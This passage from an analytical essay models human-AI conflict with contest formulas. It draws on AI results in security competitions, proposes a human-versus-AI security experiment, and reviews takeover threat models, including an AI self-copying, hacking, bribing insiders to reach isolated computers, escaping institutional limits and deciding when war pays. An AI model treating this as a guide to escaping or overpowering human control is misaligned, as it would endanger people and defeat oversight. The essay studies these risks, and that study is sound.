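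A strategist also has to predict what would happen after each possible move. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI matched or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that experts still expected top superforecasters to beat AI on conditional questions like these.

### Security competitions

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams earn points by solving computer security tasks. Several events since 2025 have let people and AI attempt the same tasks under the same rules.

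| Event | Tasks or field | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans, 2025 | 20 tasks, 403 registered teams | Best AI team in the top 5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | 62 tasks | Best listed agent solved 20 and ranked 859th |
| Dragos industrial security event, 2025 | 48 hours | One agent led after 7 hours, and five human teams later passed it |
| Live competition reported in 2026 | Same fresh tasks as human teams | Best agent's score second among the top ten human teams |

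The first two results come from *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). A team in the top 5% of registered teams has odds of about 19 to 1 in favor of beating a random one. But most registered teams solved nothing, and among those that solved at least one task, the best AI was in the top 13%, or odds of about 7 to 1. Neither figure gives the AI's odds of beating the best human team.

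Easy tasks also make it harder to see differences in ability between teams. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called CAI, reports that the agent solved 19 of the 20 tasks in the first event and that several AI teams finished with about the same score, so speed decided their order. In Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks, the ranking had much more room to separate strong teams from weak ones.

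The winner of the Dragos event depended on the time limit. According to *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), CAI had 3,300 points after three hours, when the leading human teams had between 6,300 and 7,900. It took the lead after seven hours, with 11,700 points to the leading human teams' 10,900. CAI stopped competing after about a day, and five human teams overtook it on the second day. The final table therefore compares roughly 24 hours of AI work with up to 48 hours of human work.

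*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the best agent used $96.32 of computing services and that advanced agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total running time. Tasks that were hard for people were not always hard for agents, and vice versa, so an organiser could change the winner by choosing different tasks. A single θ can't represent this effect.

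The agents from 2025 are out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting problem is that nobody was defending, because the teams raced to solve fixed tasks and couldn't obstruct one another. Many test ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring whether an AI can complete an attack, also lack active defenders. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts on such a range, which is odds of 4 to 1. If live defenders would stop two thirds of those successful attacks, its chance of success would fall to 27%. Results from the range don't show how many they would stop.

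### An experiment that would measure m

To estimate m, researchers need to run contests with live opponents and control the resources of both sides. They could hold a series of security matches between a human team and an AI on an isolated network. Each match would end in a win or a recorded draw. The sides would swap between attack and defence, so that an advantage for defenders wouldn't be mistaken for an advantage for the AI.

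The organisers would set each side's hours, budget and team size, counting each copy of the AI as a team member. Only the winner would get a prize, and neither side could keep unused resources. Both sides would then have a reason to use everything they were given, so the organisers, rather than the contestants, would determine the inputs.

A pilot study would find the handicap at which the AI wins half its matches. The main experiment could then play 75 matches at that handicap, 75 with the AI's relative resources ten times higher and 75 with them ten times lower. If m is 1, the AI should win about 50%, 91% and 9% of these matches, respectively. If there are no draws and the matches are independent, the experiment would estimate m to within about 0.24 and θ to within about 40%. It would need many different human teams, because repeated matches between the same opponents aren't independent.

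Further matches would vary time, money and team size separately. The ratio form then becomes

log-odds = c + m_T ln(T_AI/T_H) + m_B ln(B_AI/B_H) + m_N ln(N_AI/N_H),

where T is time, B is budget, N is team size and c is the AI's log-odds when all three are equal. If the three exponents turn out very different, there is no single m for "resources". Doubling people's time should also hurt the AI as much as halving its own time does, and doubling both sides' time should change nothing. If either prediction fails, the ratio form is wrong for this contest, and a precise estimate of m would be misleading.

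Some human teams should be able to practise against the AI beforehand. In Go, people beat a superhuman program only after somebody had found a weakness in its play, and an experiment without practice would miss such weaknesses.

The researchers should publish their predictions before testing larger advantages. Suppose the AI wins 90.9% of matches with ten times its break-even resources. The ratio form with m = 1 predicts that people will win about 1% of matches when the AI has a hundred times its break-even resources. A version in which luck decides 10% of matches can fit the same earlier results, but it predicts that people will win about 5%. In 150 matches, people would win one or two under the ratio form and about eight under the version with luck.

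In February, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. These projections include a date, but testing m also requires a predicted win rate and a fixed number of matches.

A new AI model would allow a second test. If m is a property of the contest and greater intelligence only raises θ, the break-even handicap should change with the new model, but the slope around it should stay the same. Even if the slope does stay the same, an estimate of m = 1 ± 0.24 would leave the odds at a thousandfold advantage between about 200 to 1 and 5,000 to 1.

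## How published arguments and models about AI conflict fill in the formula

People who argue about a conflict with a superior AI rarely write down a contest success function, but their conclusions depend on one. Those who consider an AI's victory nearly certain are assuming a large effective ratio, a high m or both, while those who expect people to hold out are assuming that something keeps the ratio small or the outcome noisy.

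### Chess and chimpanzees

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, supports its case for AI victory with two comparisons. Humans would defeat chimpanzees, which are physically stronger, even if all the world's chimpanzees united and matched humans in number. Someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will win without being able to predict his moves.

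With equal numbers, the odds against the chimpanzees seem to be θ^m, which the comparison suggests is enormous. But the humans in the comparison have guns, vehicles and factories that took many generations to accumulate. An unarmed person would probably lose to a single chimpanzee, so part of what looks like θ is stored input. An AI with a few rented servers is closer to the unarmed person, unless it can take over human industry or has time to build its own.

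In the chess comparison, both sides also start with equal resources. A player rated 2,800 has expected odds of about 5,600 to 1 against someone rated 1,300. If a pawn is worth 130 to 200 rating points, as in the games against Leela, the stronger player would have only even odds after giving up about 7.5 to 11.5 pawns' worth of material (the Leela project counts a queen as 8 pawns). We can also be confident that Carlsen will win without knowing his moves because he has a long record of rated games, but there is no such record for an AI fighting people.

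AISafety.info adds that this kind of argument works only if the space of possible strategies is large and complex, and that the real world is complex enough. Results from Hex support this condition, since larger boards gave stronger players more room to improve. But complexity mainly affects how high θ can go. It doesn't determine m, because a complicated world also has more ways for plans to go wrong.

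The article then lists things a superintelligent AI could do: build wealth, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself onto them and develop new technologies such as engineered pathogens. Most of these are ways of acquiring inputs, which is a good answer to the objection about rented servers, because a clever enough AI might not lack resources for long.

The AI's chance of winning depends heavily on how the methods combine. Suppose each of the five has an independent 30% chance of working. If any one of them is enough, the AI wins 83% of the time, but if it needs all five, it wins 0.2% of the time. AISafety.info expects an AI to chain methods together and to run many at once, so the list alone doesn't show that victory is likely.

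### A lead that keeps growing

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to neutralise its opponents' defences using few resources and at little risk. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become just as powerful but think people will lose control of it. The third group expects AI to replace people in many tasks without giving anyone such power.

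In the dominance doctrine, AI systems first take over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing, and the leader then uses its AI to develop and operate weapons. Whether a growing lead brings victory depends on the form of the contest success function. Suppose the leader has 15 units of capability, its rival has 10, and both double every year. After five years they have 480 and 320. The leader's chance of winning rises from 55% to 99.8% in the difference form with k = 0.04, but stays at 60% in the ratio form with m = 1.

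Under the ratio form, the leader therefore has to grow faster than its rival in percentage terms to improve its odds. If the leader doubled every six months and its rival doubled every year, the ratio would reach 48 to 1 after five years and the leader would win 98% of the time. Exponential growth alone doesn't produce such a difference in growth rates, but automated research might.

Neutralising every defence is also harder than winning a battle. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the leader must destroy them all before any is launched. If each attack independently succeeds 99% of the time, the leader destroys all 200 only 13% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each attack would need odds of success of about 1,900 to 1, which requires an effective ratio of about 1,900 at m = 1 or 44 at m = 2. A flaw that disabled all the weapons at once would make the task much easier.

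Amadori and colleagues also reproduce a list of experts' estimates of the risk that people lose control of superintelligence and go extinct. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at 0%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% (including deliberate misuse), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%. These estimates combine the chance that a conflict happens with the AI's chance of winning it, so they don't measure the chance of winning alone. Someone who thought an AI would win 99% of conflicts, but that a conflict had only a 10% chance of happening, would put the risk at about 10%.

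According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect superintelligence to give its developers dominance and people who expect it to cause human extinction agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people. They disagree about whether its developers can keep it under control, so their estimates may differ widely even if they agree about θ and m.

### Why a perfect strategist could still lose

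The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time in war. He is writing about states using AI against other states, but several of his reasons also apply to a conflict between people and an AI.

One reason is that military opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose people attack along one of two routes, chosen by a coin toss, and the AI has enough forces to block only one. It will stop half the attacks however intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

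In the formula, this unpredictability acts like the share of conflicts that pure luck decides. It protects people only while the AI's resources are limited, because an AI with twice the forces could block both routes. It also protects them less in a long war. If such guesses decide 40% of battles and the AI wins the rest, it wins 80% of battles but about 99% of wars that go to whoever wins most of 11 battles.

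Weisiger also points to prepared defences. Armies that disperse, hide and trade territory for time make a breakthrough difficult even along the easiest route. This is a defence multiplier, which a large enough θ can overcome. He also thinks an AI would have no reliable way to reach computers that are physically isolated from networks. That would be a stronger barrier, because an attacker with zero input loses however large its θ is. But an AI that could bribe or persuade someone with access to the building would have an input above zero.

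His third reason is that every innovation leads to countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming systems and nets. This suggests θ may be highest at the start of a conflict. Suppose an AI with the same resources as people starts with a θ of 100, and countermeasures halve it every month. At m = 1, its chance of winning a battle falls from 99% to 93% after three months and 61% after six. If the AI adapted faster than people did, θ would rise instead. Either way, the AI would have to replace the machines it lost, so its factories would limit its input.

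Other parts of Weisiger's argument apply less well to an AI fighting for itself. He expects nuclear weapons to deter attacks on a state's core interests, but an AI may have no cities or citizens to protect. It would still need power stations and chip factories. He also notes that the United States, despite its military strength, could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq, but an AI that didn't need people's cooperation might not care whether they accepted its rule.

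### How much room there is above human ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI. They also predict that AI will do little better than trained people at forecasting and persuasion. That prediction means either that θ is close to 1 for these tasks or that irreducible uncertainty limits what a higher θ can achieve.

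In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing), and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. If he is right, an AI that thinks much faster than people would have a large θ in some parts of a conflict and a modest one in others.

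*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that people have often mistaken human limits for intrinsic ones. In 1996, David Levy, an International Master who had won a bet against chess programs, predicted that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov later promoted teams of a person and a program, but the reply estimates that the person stopped contributing anything useful around 2013. It also cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy was stuck at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

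These cases show that a small advantage today doesn't imply a low maximum advantage, though they were chosen because AI succeeded. The tests described earlier give mixed evidence. AI has clearly overtaken professionals at persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a mild test of that. In forecasting, AI has roughly caught up with the best people, which is consistent with both their view and their critics'.

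How much uncertainty is irreducible may also depend on the question. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might already know the answer, so most of everyone else's uncertainty would come from ignorance rather than chance. A strategist with that understanding would face less noise than people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people alone. In the formula, AI tools multiply the human side's input. Suppose an AI has a θ of 1,000 against unaided people with equal resources. If AI tools make those people 200 times as effective, the effective ratio falls to 5, and at m = 1 the AI wins 83% of the time instead of 99.9%. This protection depends on the tools being nearly as capable as the hostile AI and staying on the human side.

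The AI Futures Project makes a broader objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks claims about what AI can't do would become irrelevant once the improved systems exist. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and would remain even if it improved itself.

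The two sides are partly discussing different terms of the formula. Self-improvement raises θ, while outside limits keep the AI's input small. If institutions held an AI to a thousandth of the human side's resources, a θ of 10,000 would still give it an effective ratio of 10. The AI might also use its intelligence to escape the limits. *AI is not normal technology* concedes that the most powerful people are not the smartest, but points out that they can hire smart people and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly an AI could use a high θ to gain more input.

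### Models of races between developers

A formal model needs a specific form and a value for its parameter, but there is often little evidence for the choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the difference form with k = 1/σ, where σ is the level of technological uncertainty. It cites Hirshleifer, and Jia and colleagues, for the form, but gives no data for the σ values in its illustrations, 0.1 and 0.2. It does base another parameter, a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, on surveys of experts.

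In the model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's lead, but if a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything. The last two columns show how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause.

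| σ | k | Chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 95% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 54% | none | none |

The case for a moratorium depends heavily on σ. When σ is 1, racing adds so little to a state's chance of winning that pausing is always better. When σ is 0.05, a state whose rival is racing would pause only if a catastrophe were more than 50 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

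The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. A chance of a draw would represent that uncertainty better.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how the price of computing power affects safety when developers compete. It uses the ratio form with m = 1 and takes the performance of each developer's system as the input. Performance is a power of the computing used to improve it, and in one of the paper's main examples it grows with the square root. In that example, m is 0.5 in terms of computing power, so a developer that uses ten times as much of this computing as its rival wins 76% of the time. If m were 2 for performance, it would win 91% of the time.

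Jensen and colleagues cite experiments on how AI performance grows with computing, including Jones's work on Hex. Those experiments support the link between computing and performance, but they don't show how performance determines who wins a race between companies.

One of their results doesn't depend on m. When the developers are identical, a higher computing price makes a disaster less likely only if doubling all spending, on safety and performance alike, would make the systems less safe. Changing m is equivalent to measuring performance on a different scale, so it doesn't affect this condition.

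Another result is more sensitive to m. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as we like, because a developer with no serious rivals can concentrate on safety. The subsidized developer would need 9,801 times its rival's computing at m = 1, but only 99 times at m = 2, for its computing advantage alone to give it a 99% chance of winning.

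Both models are about rival states or developers, and Park and Tegmark's is about rival human movements. The contestants have similar abilities and compete to build something first. Even a well-measured σ or m for such a race might be wrong for a later conflict between the winner's AI and people.

### When war is worth fighting

Goldstein (2025) does consider a conflict between people and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he treats war as a costly lottery. If an AI already holds a share q of the available resources, has a chance p of winning all of them, and expects war to destroy a proportion d, it prefers war when

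p(1 − d) > q.

Suppose the AI holds half the resources and war would destroy 20% of them. It prefers war if its chance of winning is above 62.5%, or odds of 5 to 3. In the ratio form, the effective ratio needed for those odds falls as m rises and the conflict becomes more decisive, from 2.8 at m = 0.5 to 1.7 at m = 1 and 1.3 at m = 2.

Goldstein takes the chance of victory, p, as given and warns that there is no obvious way to derive it from an AI's test scores. He limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks a model of strategic conflict would be as irrelevant to a far stronger system as it is to people stepping on anthills.

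Since war destroys resources, there is always a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war if they agree about p and trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both conditions are unlikely to hold between people and AI. In the ratio form, a disagreement about m alone can prevent a deal. Suppose both sides know that the AI's effective ratio is 3, but the AI believes m is 2 and people believe it is 0.5. The AI thinks it would win 90% of the time, so after the destruction it expects 72% of the original resources. People think they would win 37% of the time and expect 29%. Together they expect 101%, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

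A deal with the AI is hard to trust because the AI may later become stronger and demand new terms. People who foresee this have a reason to attack early. If the AI's effective ratio rises from 1 to 4, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% at m = 0.5, 80% at m = 1 and 94% at m = 2. People therefore have a stronger reason to attack before the AI improves when the conflict is more decisive (higher m).

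### Bargaining with an AI that doesn't need people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful arrangement would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. His model doesn't include a probability of victory. If the AI doesn't care about people, their leverage may come from supplying things it depends on or from being able to impose losses on it if bargaining fails. He measures both as fractions of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity. The AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources that people need.

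That share can be small. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people need only 1% of them in Mohseni's model. But he assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people and the losses they can inflict shrink relative to its output. If people can destroy 10 units of output, they can destroy 20% of an AI's output when it produces 50 units, but only 2% when it produces 500.

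The contest formulas apply here if we assume that failed bargaining leads to a fight in which the loser gets nothing. If the AI no longer needs people, the fraction of its output it expects to lose by fighting equals people's chance of winning, plus any damage it suffers while winning. Ignoring that damage, people who need 1% of resources have enough leverage while their chance of winning is above 1%. This holds until the AI's effective ratio reaches 9,801 at m = 0.5, 99 at m = 1 or about 10 at m = 2.

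A lasting element of luck would change this conclusion. If luck decided 4% of conflicts, people's chance of winning could never fall below 2%, so an AI that wanted to avoid the risk would always have a reason to offer them more than the 1% they need. However, Mohseni also shows that the existence of such a deal doesn't guarantee that people will get it. An AI with enough bargaining power would offer them only slightly more than they could expect without a deal, which may leave them worse off than they were before AI.
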